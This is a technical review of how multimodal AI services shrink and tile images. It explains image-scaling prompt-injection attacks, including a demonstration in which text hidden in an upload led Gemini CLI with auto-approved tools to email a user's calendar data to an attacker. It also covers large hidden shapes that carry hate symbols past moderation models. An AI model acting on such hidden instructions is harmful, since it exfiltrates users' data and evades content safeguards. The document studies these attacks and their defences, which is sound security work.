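When an image's width and height are each reduced tenfold, nearest-neighbour resampling uses at most 1% of the pixels, two-pixel bilinear at most 4% and four-pixel bicubic at most 16%. Area resampling uses all of them. The smaller the share, the easier it is to control the resized image without visibly changing the original. Someone who supplies the image can lower the share by making it larger.

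### Attacks on image classifiers

The first *image-scaling attacks* date from 2019, when most vision systems were classifiers that labeled small pictures of a fixed size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automatically generated images whose apparent subject changed when software shrank them. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021), a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, reproduces one of their examples, in which a group of sheep becomes a wolf. The attacks also caused obvious errors in cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, although the companies had not disclosed how they resized images. Because the picture changes before the model receives it, the attack does not depend on which model is used.

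Quiring and colleagues traced these attacks to the gaps between kernels. An attack succeeds only if the reduced image shows what the attacker wants and the full-size image still looks harmless. They tested both conditions on 600 pairs of photographs, with two- to tenfold reductions and VGG19, a standard classifier that takes 224-by-224-pixel images.

The attacks easily met the first condition, as nearly all the altered images received the attacker's chosen label after shrinking. The success rate was lowest with Pillow's bilinear method, at 87%. Whether the attacks met the second condition depended on the kernel. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to name what they saw in the full-size images. With OpenCV's and TensorFlow's methods, participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the reduction was more than fivefold. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they spotted the hidden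 picture every time.

They then designed attacks against the safer methods. Against Pillow, attacks that could change only a few pixels, but by any amount, almost never worked, with success rates of 0% for bilinear and 0.83% for bicubic. Against area resampling, the attacks always produced the intended label, but they overwrote so much of the original that the hidden picture was visible in every case. This is because area resampling averages the pixels in each block, so turning a white block black requires blackening all of them.

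Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter for systems that must keep a vulnerable resizing method. Before resizing, the filter replaces each pixel the method will use with the median of nearby pixels the method will ignore. The filter stopped every standard attack and restored the original label in at least 99.6% of cases. It also changed the label of about 1% of unaltered images. Attackers who knew about the filter could defeat it only by altering so many pixels that most people noticed.

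### The 2025 demonstration on production systems

With a multimodal model, the small image can contain written instructions, and a model connected to other software may be able to carry them out. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that this was possible in several commercial products. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists six ways in which the attack worked:

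- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for working with Gemini
- Vertex AI Studio, where developers test models on Google's cloud
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent service from another company

In these products, the user did not see the reduced image that the model received. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size upload, and Gemini CLI displayed no preview. Even a careful user who inspected the original file would have had little chance of noticing the text.

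The most serious demonstration was a data theft through Gemini CLI. Trail of Bits had connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and email. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside tools. Zapier's default configuration set "trust" to true, so Gemini CLI approved every Zapier action without asking the user. When the user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, its hidden text led the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

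The attack worked because resizing made the instruction visible to the model and automatic approval let the model act on it. If the system had required the user to approve each action, the user would have seen a request to send calendar data to a stranger and could have refused it.

Trail of Bits showed that its attacks were possible but did not report how often they succeeded. The team had to work out each product's resizing method before attacking it, but it released a free tool for making and studying such images, which reduces the skill required.

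### How Google responded

Google reportedly acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in its default settings, because the attack requires a user to override the default safety settings. The source for this is AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a second-hand summary of a news report. Google's reply can be reconciled with Trail of Bits' account, since automatic approval was the default in Zapier's configuration and not necessarily in Gemini CLI. But the reply addresses the theft more than the resizing, because the mismatch between the displayed and the received image in Vertex AI Studio did not depend on the Zapier setting.

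Some general protections already existed. Two months earlier, Google (2025) had described a notice that users receive when Gemini's defences block malicious instructions in a file. Gemini CLI also received a security fix in July 2025, but SC Media reports that it addressed a different vulnerability, which let hidden commands send out data.

Google has since moved from Gemini 2.5's image processing to the newer token budgets, though not necessarily because of image-scaling attacks. Smaller budgets may increase the risk of these attacks. Vohra and Xu estimate that an image 8,000 pixels wide shrinks about 3.5-fold at Gemini's "high" setting and about sixfold at "low". If the resizing method used a fixed kernel, the greater shrinkage would leave wider gaps between the pixels it samples.

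### The Chameleon study

A few months after the demonstration, *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) tested how often such attacks work on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike earlier attacks, this one used the model's replies to improve the altered image over several rounds. It succeeded in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another, a difference small enough to be chance.

These rates are weaker evidence than they seem because the trials used only 20 images and one model, and the abstract gives a different success rate (84.5%) from the results section. The abstract also compares Chameleon with non-adaptive attacks that succeeded 32.1% of the time, but the results section doesn't include this comparison, so the paper doesn't support its claim that adapting to the model's replies works better.

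It is also unclear whether Zeeshan and Satti or Google's service shrank the images. They refer to Gemini's internal preprocessing, but they describe scaling the image themselves before the model receives it. They also report similar success with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. Google chooses the method inside its own service, so this suggests that they did at least some of the shrinking themselves. If so, the success rates would mainly measure how Gemini reacts to an image that has already changed, not how often a hidden message gets through Google's pipeline.

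Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but they measured this with a formula rather than with human viewers. The average difference from the original equalled about 18 to 22 brightness levels out of 255. By the measure that Quiring and colleagues used, a difference under about 14 levels is a close match, and one over 45 means the image no longer passes for the original, so a typical Chameleon image falls in between. Zeeshan and Satti tested no defences.

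### Defences that remove the cause

The surest remedy is for services to stop shrinking images. Trail of Bits recommends that they limit the dimensions of uploads and reject anything larger, as OpenAI's default setting does. However, users with large images then have to shrink or crop them first. Their own software may introduce the same aliasing, although they can look at the file before sending it.

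Even if a service still shrinks some images, a size limit makes hidden content harder to disguise, though not impossible, because it caps the reduction factor. Claude's limit of 8,000 pixels per side means that no accepted image can shrink more than about 4.1-fold. At that ratio, a two-pixel bilinear kernel would use at most 23% of the pixels, compared with 4% for a tenfold reduction.

If a service has to shrink images, anti-aliased resampling addresses the cause directly, but experts disagree about how far to rely on it. Quiring and colleagues recommend area resampling wherever its blurring does no harm, and their tests with tailored attacks support this. Trail of Bits argues that looking for the least vulnerable algorithm is not a robust approach. The case for area resampling is strong for the problem Quiring and colleagues studied, in which a few pixels control the whole result. But they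 judged an attack by whether people could recognize a hidden photograph of an object. Their results may not carry over fully to prompt injection, because a short instruction might need less contrast than a photograph, and a model might read text that a person overlooks.

Anti-aliasing also cannot remove coarse shapes that survive every resampling method. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested such images in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* and found that area resampling barely changed the attack's success rate.

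Services that do not want to change their resizing can try to detect manipulated images instead. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes this approach, arguing that Quiring and colleagues' area resampling defence is incompatible with systems built around other methods and that their filter can degrade image quality. Quiring and colleagues had objected that detection alone is not enough, since a system still has to do something with the images it rejects. In 2023, some of the same researchers presented their own detectors in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck). These detectors reliably caught attacks that changed the entire reduced image, even when the attacker adapted to them. They also performed well when only a small part had changed, which is closer to the case of a short hidden instruction. Detection does not fix the resizing flaw, so any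 manipulated image a detector misses still changes when the service shrinks it.

### Defences that limit the damage

A preview gives the user a chance to notice hidden text before the model acts on it. Trail of Bits recommends previews for every transformation, including in command-line and programming tools. The preview has to be the exact image that the model receives. If a web page lets the browser shrink the original, the browser may use a different resampling method and produce a different picture. Xiao and colleagues included browsers among their attack targets. Previews are of little use when no one is watching, for example when an agent collects images from websites on its own.

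Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, because it works against every kind of malicious instruction. Text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action, such as sending an email, unless the user explicitly confirms it. The firm's later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), also recommends the "action selector" pattern, in which a model can only choose from actions the developer approved in advance.

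Asking for confirmation would probably have prevented the calendar theft if the user had read the request. It doesn't protect the user when the answer itself is harmful. If someone asks a model to summarize a scanned contract that contains a hidden instruction to leave out a clause, the model can comply without using any tools, so the user is never asked to confirm anything.

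## Large hidden shapes that models see only in a reduced image

Some hidden content is so large that it survives every method of shrinking. In a well-known AI-generated picture, people walk down a busy street at night, and their clothes together form the word "OBEY". A person who squints or steps back can read it easily. A multimodal model that receives such a picture at full size usually describes the scene and misses the word, but it can often read the word in a thumbnail.

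### Coarse and fine detail

Every picture combines patterns of different *spatial frequency*, which is how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a large area, such as the light and dark regions of a face. High frequencies are rapid changes, such as hair, wrinkles or brickwork. Blurring a picture removes its high frequencies, and subtracting the blurred version from the original leaves only the high ones. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, used this to put two pictures, A and B, into one:

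**hybrid image = blurred A + (B − blurred B)**

A viewer sees B up close and A from a distance. In one of their examples, the people look sad up close, but their expressions change when the viewer steps back a few metres. Hoiem explains in *Project #0*, a university assignment on the technique, that fine detail tends to dominate perception whenever it is visible, but only the coarse part can be seen from far away.

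AI-generated illusions have a similar structure: realistic detail fills a scene whose broad pattern of light and dark stays close to the shape of a word or symbol. A letter 600 pixels tall in a picture 1,000 pixels wide spans about 21 of Claude's 28-pixel tokens from top to bottom, each of which mostly contains a detail such as a piece of a coat or a window. Shrinking the picture to a width of 64 pixels reduces the letter to about 38 pixels tall, or fewer than two tokens, and blurs the coats and windows into plain light and dark.

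Unlike patterns created by aliasing, a large hidden shape appears in the reduced image whichever resampling method is used, because it is present in the average brightness of whole regions at every scale.

People also need to adjust how they view these images. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten people on characters hidden in scenes and textures. With no time limit, they read about 99% of the characters, and all ten squinted or moved back without being told to. When each image appeared for only one second, accuracy fell to 60%. A model given one fixed version of an image cannot make this adjustment unless someone supplies a reduced copy or a tool for making one.

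Neural networks can, in principle, recognize coarse shapes. *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022) tested vision models on 63,000 hybrid images of fruit and found that their predictions qualitatively matched human perception. Today's multimodal models have difficulty with such shapes, apparently because fine detail interferes with recognizing them.

### Hateful messages that moderation systems missed

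In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether such images could carry hate speech past moderation systems. They combined 62 messages (23 slurs or slang terms and 39 images of hate symbols) with 30 harmless scenes to generate 1,860 pictures. Three team members independently labelled every picture, looking first at the original and then, if they saw no message, at blurred and reduced versions.

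The annotators judged by majority vote that 1,031 pictures showed the message plainly, 540 showed it only under closer inspection and 289 did not show it completely. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.783 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But they knew the list of possible messages, so ordinary users might notice fewer.

The test set was the 1,571 pictures with a recognizable message. The table shows the share of messages that six moderation classifiers and nine multimodal models flagged as hateful, both when the messages were shown openly and when they were hidden in a scene. The multimodal models' results are averages over three prompts, two of which told them to look for hidden patterns.

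| System | Open speech | Open symbols | Hidden speech | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4% | 3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft Image Moderation | 0% | 13% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation | 22% | 44% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65% | 23% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Q16 | 70% | 85% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4V | 83% | 54% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
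| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 87% | 90% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2 | 87% | 90% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26% | 59% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| LLaVA-Next | 9% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 74% | 82% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| CogVLM | 35% | 80% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| CogVLM-2 | 39% | 18% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Some of the low scores are weak evidence about hidden shapes, because models such as OpenAI's Omni and Microsoft's Image Moderation also missed nearly all of the openly displayed messages. GPT-4o's result is stronger evidence, because it flagged every open message but only 2% to 3% of the hidden ones. Q16, an open-source classifier, did best on hidden messages, but every picture in this test was hateful, so a classifier that flagged a picture because of something else in the scene would also have been counted as correct.

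A prompt that led the models through the search step by step raised LLaVA-Next's scores to 10.2% on speech and 9.0% on symbols, the highest of any model, but slightly lowered most other models' scores. When Qu and colleagues hid harmless digits in 260 pictures, no model identified more than 9.5% of them, so reluctance to discuss hateful content does not fully explain the low scores.

The team traced the problem to the vision encoder. Q16, the safety checker, LLaVA and CogVLM all use versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. CLIP gave similar vectors to pictures of the same scene even when they contained different messages, and these vectors were closer to a description of the scene than to the text of the message. One likely reason is that captions usually describe the most prominent things in a picture, so training on them would have taught CLIP little about hidden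 messages.

Simple image processing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The processing blurred each picture and then equalized its histogram, which spreads out the brightness values to increase contrast.

### Newer models and larger letters

The systems in that study are old by late-2026 standards, but newer models have the same weakness. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GestaltBench*, tested eleven models on 394 scenes of 512 by 512 pixels, each with a hidden English word. The prompt explained that parts of the scene formed letters and told the model to view the image as if from a distance or while squinting. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, read 8.4% of the words. Seven people read 82.9% of the words in a sample.

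GPT-5.5 read 2.0%, less than GPT-4o's 4.6%, so general progress between those releases did not improve results on this task. The models had no tools and gave a single answer of limited length. A model with image-editing tools might do better by shrinking the picture.

Tu and colleagues found that hidden characters can become harder for a model to read as they get larger. Their images measure 1000 by 1000 pixels and hide digits, letters or Chinese characters in realistic scenes or in textures such as stripes and dots. In the textures, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74% of characters up to 150 pixels across, 17% of those between 200 and 500 pixels, and under 2% of those 600 pixels or larger. In Vohra and Xu's eye exam, by contrast, larger letters were easier to read.

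Realistic scenes were even harder. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read only 3% to 5% of the characters in them, but 87% to 95% of the same characters on a plain white background.

Tu and colleagues call the cause *high-frequency attention bias*. They measured how much of CLIP's strongest attention fell on the character in an image. Nearly all of it did for plain characters, but only 59.6% did for illusions. The share rose to 73.7% when they removed some of the high frequencies and left the low ones unchanged. The same intervention on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved attention back toward the characters and improved their reading. Because removing fine detail improved reading, the evidence that such detail is a distraction is stronger than a correlation alone would be.

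### Shrinking the image to 128 pixels or less

In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tried the most direct remedy, shrinking the image until the fine detail is gone. Their benchmark, HC-Bench, contains 112 AI-generated pictures between 512 and 1,440 pixels in size. Half hide text, in Latin or other scripts, and half hide objects such as faces, animals and vehicles.

Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found almost none of the hidden content in full-size images. The best score on direct questions was 5.4%. Worked examples and instructions to zoom or adjust the contrast hardly helped, and questions that named the hidden content raised the best score only to 10.7%.

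After Li, Cai and Wang shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models scored between 91% and 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, went from 0% to 98% on text and from 0% to 100% on objects. In the abstract, they claim more than 99% accuracy, but many of the individual results are lower. The remaining errors occurred where thin strokes had merged or where unusual objects, such as Cologne Cathedral, had unclear outlines at that size.

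The best size fell within a narrow range. All five models tested could read the words "New York" hidden in one picture at 32 to 128 pixels, but none could at larger sizes. Changing the brightness and contrast at full size almost never worked.

These results probably overstate detection somewhat, because the protocol allowed a follow-up question that named the hidden content if the model failed to find it, and HC-Bench has no pictures without hidden content to reveal false alarms. The improvement from shrinking also depends on the model. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) ran the benchmark on Qwen2-VL-2B, a much smaller model than most of those Li, Cai and Wang tested. It found 17.0% of the hidden content in full-size images, but only 2.7% in images shrunk to 64 pixels. Chen and Soydaner suggest that such small images gave this model too little information.

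### Detectors that combine several views

A moderation system does not know in advance how large a hidden shape is, so it cannot choose the right amount of shrinking. Chen and Soydaner's answer, *Adaptive View Retrieval*, produces seven views of each image:

- the original
- a version with enhanced contrast
- a version that shows edges and closes the gaps between them
- three versions that separate a likely figure from its background
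- a blurred version that keeps only coarse structure

The system compares these views with a library of known slurs, symbols and harmless digits, after processing every library entry in the same seven ways. CLIP turns each view into a vector, and a small trained network decides how much weight each view deserves for the image in question. The score for library entry *j* is

**S(j) = τ × Σ αₖ × cₖ(j)**

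where αₖ is the weight of view *k*, cₖ(*j*) is the similarity between the image and the entry in that view, and τ is a learned scaling factor. The entry with the highest score is the best match. Another small network uses the weighted views to decide whether the image is harmful.

Chen and Soydaner tested the system on Qu and colleagues' pictures, including those with hidden digits. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful pictures flagged and the share of harmless pictures accepted. Adaptive View Retrieval reached 93.2%, where guessing would score 50%. A detector trained similarly, but only on the original view, reached 79.5%, and no single fixed filter exceeded about 60%.

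Chen and Soydaner got the 79.5% result without retraining CLIP, so its vectors for the original pictures must have carried some evidence of the hidden messages. In those cases, the information survived but was not used.

The weak results for fixed filters also limit what we can conclude from Qu and colleagues' success with blurring and contrast. Their scores counted only hateful pictures, so they did not measure false alarms, which Chen and Soydaner found were also caused by filters that made hidden hate easier to see. The trained network used different views for different targets, relying mostly on the blurred view for slurs but making more use of the figure and background views for clearly visible symbols.

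Using several views seems to matter more than how they are weighted. When every view received equal weight, balanced accuracy was still 89.1%. The full system scored four percentage points higher, which is not much more than the standard deviation of 3.1 points across its three training runs.

Adaptive View Retrieval suits platforms that already keep lists of banned symbols, because they can add new symbols without retraining the system. It is not designed to discover unknown messages, and its performance drops on families of symbols that were absent from training. In testing, it flagged 9.4% of the pictures with harmless digits. The test included no ordinary photographs, which make up most of what a platform receives, so the false-alarm rate in practice is unknown.

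On HC-Bench, the seven views raised Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 17.0% to 98.2%, counting a success if the model answered correctly from any one view. A real system would also need a way to choose among the seven answers when they conflict.

Tu and colleagues avoid that problem with SMSP, a method that gives the model the original image together with three copies blurred and shrunk by different amounts. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on their hidden characters from 13.0% to 84.0%. One copy would not have been enough, because the best amount of reduction depends on the size of the character. With the original and only the most reduced copy, the model read 76% of the large characters and 47% of the small ones. With the original and only the least reduced copy, it read 15% of the large characters and 88% of the small ones.

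After Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 of their illusions, the model did better on similar images but about the same as before on illusions that hid other kinds of content.

### Hidden instructions and web agents

If a model can read a word only after the image is shrunk, someone could use this for prompt injection. Zhao and colleagues studied images that hide an instruction in textured scenes such as foliage or woven fabric. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash on 300 of these images, each 512 by 512 pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the full-size image left out the hidden text and its description of the reduced image included it.

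The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The effect was strong only when the image became very small. But Zhao and colleagues had optimized the images for 64 pixels, so the low rates at larger sizes don't rule out attacks designed for those sizes. They also judged success only by the models' outputs, so the rates don't show whether a person would overlook the text.

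Agents rarely obeyed the hidden instructions they read. Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages and observed agents that could click on the page's controls. The rate at which the model perceived the hidden instruction rose from 37.3% in the baseline condition to 67.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 12.7% to 30.3% for GPT-4o. With 300 cases per condition, harmful actions rose from 7 (2.3%) to 12 (4.0%) for Gemini and from 5 (1.7%) to 11 (3.7%) for GPT-4o. These increases are small enough to be chance.

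Ordinary filters worked no better against the attack than area resampling. In a separate test where the attack succeeded 68% of the time, median filtering, JPEG compression, mild blurring and random masking left its success rate between 67% and 69%.

Zhao and colleagues' own defence, *ScaleGuard*, compares the image at 512 pixels with nine reduced versions, made at three sizes with three resampling methods. It rejects the image if text that is absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard lowered the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The attackers then retrained their generator on images that had escaped detection. Against 40 of these new attacks, ScaleGuard still lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

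ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 matched clean images, but with a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. ScaleGuard also needs ten readings of every image, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay. When they applied a stricter rule for deciding whether a model had read the text, the defence still helped, but its advantage over the adapted attack was no longer statistically significant.

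### Consequences for services that keep large images

At default settings, the main services keep well over 1,000 pixels on an image's long side. Images the size of those in HC-Bench therefore reach the model with their fine detail intact, and the results above suggest that the model will often miss a large hidden shape in them. A bigger token budget doesn't solve this, because it preserves more of the detail that interferes with recognizing the shape.

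The same pixel limits offer some protection against the attack Zhao and colleagues studied, since these services do not normally reduce a 512-pixel image to 64 pixels. An application that makes thumbnails before it calls the model could lose that protection. So for services that keep images large, these hidden shapes are more of a concern for evasion than for prompt injection, especially when the service also uses the model for moderation.

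Sending the model only a reduced image would be a bad solution. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B their three processed copies without the original, its score on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, fell from 71.0% to 25.5%. Adding the original brought the score back up to 68.0%. The extra copies nearly tripled the number of input tokens and increased running time by about a third, so a service might reserve them for moderation or for images that look suspicious.

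Shrinking an image can remove a blind spot as well as create one. If an 8,000-pixel-wide drone photo is shrunk to 128 pixels, a 20-pixel car becomes a third of a pixel wide and disappears. But a word hidden across half of the photo is still 64 pixels wide, and a model that missed it at full size may now read it.

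## Cutting images into tiles and zooming in

A 20-pixel car in an 8000 by 6000 photo keeps more of its pixels if the model receives the photo in pieces, because each piece gets its own tokens. Tiled models such as InternVL3 split images internally, applications can split them before calling the model, and some models crop images while working on a question. These methods can recover small details, but they use more tokens and may cut through objects. When the model chooses the crop, the result also depends on it choosing the right area.

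### How a tiled model divides an image

*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for InternVL 1.5, an open model whose approach several later ones adopted. Its example is an image of 800 by 1300 pixels. The processor has a list of 35 grids, one for every arrangement of 1 to 12 tiles in rows and columns. It divides the image's width by its height (0.62) and picks the grid with the closest ratio of columns to rows, here two columns by three rows (0.67). If several grids have the same ratio, the processor gives priority to one with no more than twice the image's area.

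The processor then resizes the image to fill the grid. The tiles measure 448 by 448 pixels, so the image becomes 896 by 1344, and everything in it becomes about 8% wider relative to its height. Small images can grow much more. *BlueLM-V-3B* (2024), which describes a model for phones, gives the example of a strip of 380 by 76 pixels. With 384-pixel tiles, InternVL 1.5's rule enlarges the strip to 25 times its area, filling five tiles without adding any detail.

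Padding avoids the distortion but can create its own blind spot. LLaVA-1.5, an older fixed-size model, adds grey borders to make every image square. *LLaVA-UHD* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on coloured rectangles surrounded by the same grey, asking for the colour at the edge of the image. In 87% to 100% of trials, the model named the rectangle's colour instead of grey, because it had no way to tell padding from content.

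The encoder turns each tile separately into 256 tokens. The model adds an overview of 448 by 448 pixels, so the example image's six tiles and the overview take 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. The language model receives all of them in one sequence, which has to show where each tile belongs. Xu and colleagues' own model separates tiles in a row with a comma and rows with a line break. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes special tokens for the tiles' positions and another that marks the overview.

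Content moderation is one reason to accept the extra tokens. *Xuanwu* (2026) presents a moderation model that uses up to 12 tiles and an overview. Its developers wanted it to catch tiny watermarks in image corners and small distorted text.

### What goes wrong at the seams

The processor cuts the image without regard to what is in it. In a large grid of 448-pixel tiles, an object 40 pixels wide has about a 9% chance (40/448) of lying across a vertical seam. If the object is also 40 pixels tall, the chance that it crosses a vertical or horizontal seam is about 17%. When Shi and colleagues split their test images into two-by-two grids without overlap, the seams cut through 9% to 19% of the targets. The language model has to recognize an object cut this way from separately encoded fragments.

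Overlapping tiles solve this problem if the overlap is at least as wide as the object. Suppose each tile is 448 pixels wide and a new one starts every 408 pixels. A 40-pixel object that starts before pixel 408 ends before pixel 448, so it fits in the first tile. An object that starts later fits in the second. With the same overlap in both directions, a large image needs about 21% more tokens. *Mini-Monkey* (2024) instead proposes adding a second grid whose seams fall in different places.

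Overlapping tiles can also make a model count the same object more than once. In March 2024, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to count four shapes in different parts of an image. It answered correctly 66% of the time, but said eight 5% of the time and sixteen 2% of the time. They suspect that the service's tiles overlapped, so that some shapes appeared in two or four of them. They inferred this only from the answers, and OpenAI's current models no longer use that scheme.

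Tiling can make a model worse at judging where objects are, even when no tile boundary cuts through an object. In *LLaVA-UHD v3*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model to encode images whole and another to encode them in tiles. They tested both on pictures in which each shape fell inside a single tile. The tiled version scored 62.6% on spatial questions, while the whole-image version scored 73.6%. When asked where an object lay relative to the centre, the tiled version made errors in a cross-shaped pattern, doing worst with objects directly above, below, left or right of the centre.

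*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in the same series, reached the opposite overall result. Tiles beat whole-image encoding by 0.5 to 1.7 points on average across eight benchmarks, and by 3.6 to 5.5 points on text reading. None of the eight benchmarks tests spatial position on its own, so the two results are compatible. Tiling seems to help models read fine detail but make them worse at judging where things are across tiles. *NVLM* (2024) similarly found that tiling improved text reading but sometimes made reasoning worse.

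The overview restores much of the lost context. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish trained the same small model with and without an overview. The table shows its accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Input | GQA (objects and relations) | ScienceQA (image questions) | TextVQA (text in photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, resized | 54.1% | 71.3% | 53.0% |
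| 2×2 tiles | 50.8% | 73.5% | 39.8% |
| 2×2 tiles and overview | 54.2% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| 3×3 tiles | 38.5% | 66.1% | 36.3% |
| 3×3 tiles and overview | 53.8% | 80.2% | 49.6% |

On GQA, the overview made up for almost all of the loss. On TextVQA, the tiled versions did worse than the whole image even with an overview, contrary to Fang and colleagues' results on text. Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues, who used a much smaller encoder and simply concatenated the tiles, suggest that the concatenation may be the cause.

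### When one pixel changes the grid

A change in size that a person could hardly notice can switch an image to a different grid. Under InternVL 1.5's rule, an image of 849 by 1200 pixels gets two columns and three rows. If it is two pixels wider, three columns and four rows fit better, and the number of tiles doubles from 6 to 12. The image then takes 3,328 tokens instead of 1,792, a letter 10 pixels tall is enlarged to 15 pixels instead of 11, and the seams between tiles move.

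Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, measured how often such switches change a model's answers. They tested seven open models on questions about photos, documents and charts. From each image they made two pairs of copies, and the copies in a pair differed by one pixel in height or width. In the first pair the extra pixel switched the grid, and in the second it did not. They then compared how often a model's answer flipped between right and wrong:

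**excess = flip rate when the grid changes − flip rate when it stays the same**

The excess averaged 5.6 percentage points, ranging from 3.8 on everyday photos to 7.3 on documents. Three of the seven models are Qwen versions that do not use tiles. The extra pixel changed their token grid, so the problem is not limited to tiled designs.

Because the extra pixel also alters the picture slightly, Lin and colleagues ran the same image through both grids. Changing only the grid flipped answers more often than changing only the picture, by 3.6 to 7.9 points.

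In many of these errors, the model had received the information it needed. In one case, MiniCPM-V-4.5 changed its answer from 24 to 1 when it switched from four tiles to two. It could still read the 24 from the same tokens when told where to look. Lin and colleagues checked 300 errors caused by switching the grid, and in 59.3% of them the model could read out the full answer this way.

An experiment on LLaVA-NeXT suggests why. Lin and colleagues blocked the language model's attention to the image region that held the answer, and subtracted the effect of blocking other regions. Blocking the answer region changed 82% of answers under the grid that had led to a correct answer, but only 39% under the grid that had led to an error, apparently because the model had made less use of that region under the second grid.

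No simple fix is available yet. Asking the model to check its answer corrected 18.5% of the errors where the information was readable. Lin and colleagues raised the total to 97.2%, but only with hints from people who knew where the answer was. Using the same grid for both copies made answers more consistent but not always more accurate.

The 5.6 points apply only to the minority of images at the edge between two grids. Still, cropping a screenshot or exporting a file can easily change its size by a pixel. All four benchmarks use ordinary questions, so it is unknown how often a moderation decision would flip.

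### Tiles and zooms on 601 questions

Vohra and Xu tested what an application can gain by cutting up photos itself. They asked their 601 questions about small objects, sending each photo in several ways. For the tiled version, they sent an overview followed by a grid of tiles, each overlapping its neighbours by a tenth, in a single request. For the *two-step zoom*, they first asked the model which region it needed, then cut that region from the original, with a margin, and sent it with the overview. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

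| Model | Whole photo | 2×2 tiles | Up to 3×3 tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 82.0% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.5% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

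Claude's and Gemini's accuracy rose by 11.1 to 14.5 points with up to nine tiles. Gemini's "ultra high" setting, which doubles the token budget for the whole photo, added only 3.7 to 5.5 points.

GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 50.7% to 83.7% for a different reason. OpenAI's default setting rejected the photo for 215 questions, and Vohra and Xu counted each rejection as a wrong answer. Sol already scored 79.0% on the photos the service accepted, so most of its gain came from avoiding rejections.

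Tiles helped even on photos that Claude received at full size, where they could not restore any pixels. They added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think tiles help because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo. The language model still had just as much to search, since it received the overview and all the tiles together. The benefit may therefore arise in the encoder, or because the model receives each object twice.

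Tiling can make text easier to recover from the encoder's output without improving the model's answers. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, Santillana (2026) trained a model to read screenshots of security software. With 2×2 tiles, the accuracy of a probe that identified characters from the encoder's output rose from 61% to 86% in one text field and from 62% to 79% in another. But when Santillana trained the model itself on tiles, it passed the test on one of nine fields, down from two, and invented answers more often. The model has about a billion parameters, and the commercial models clearly make better use of tiles.

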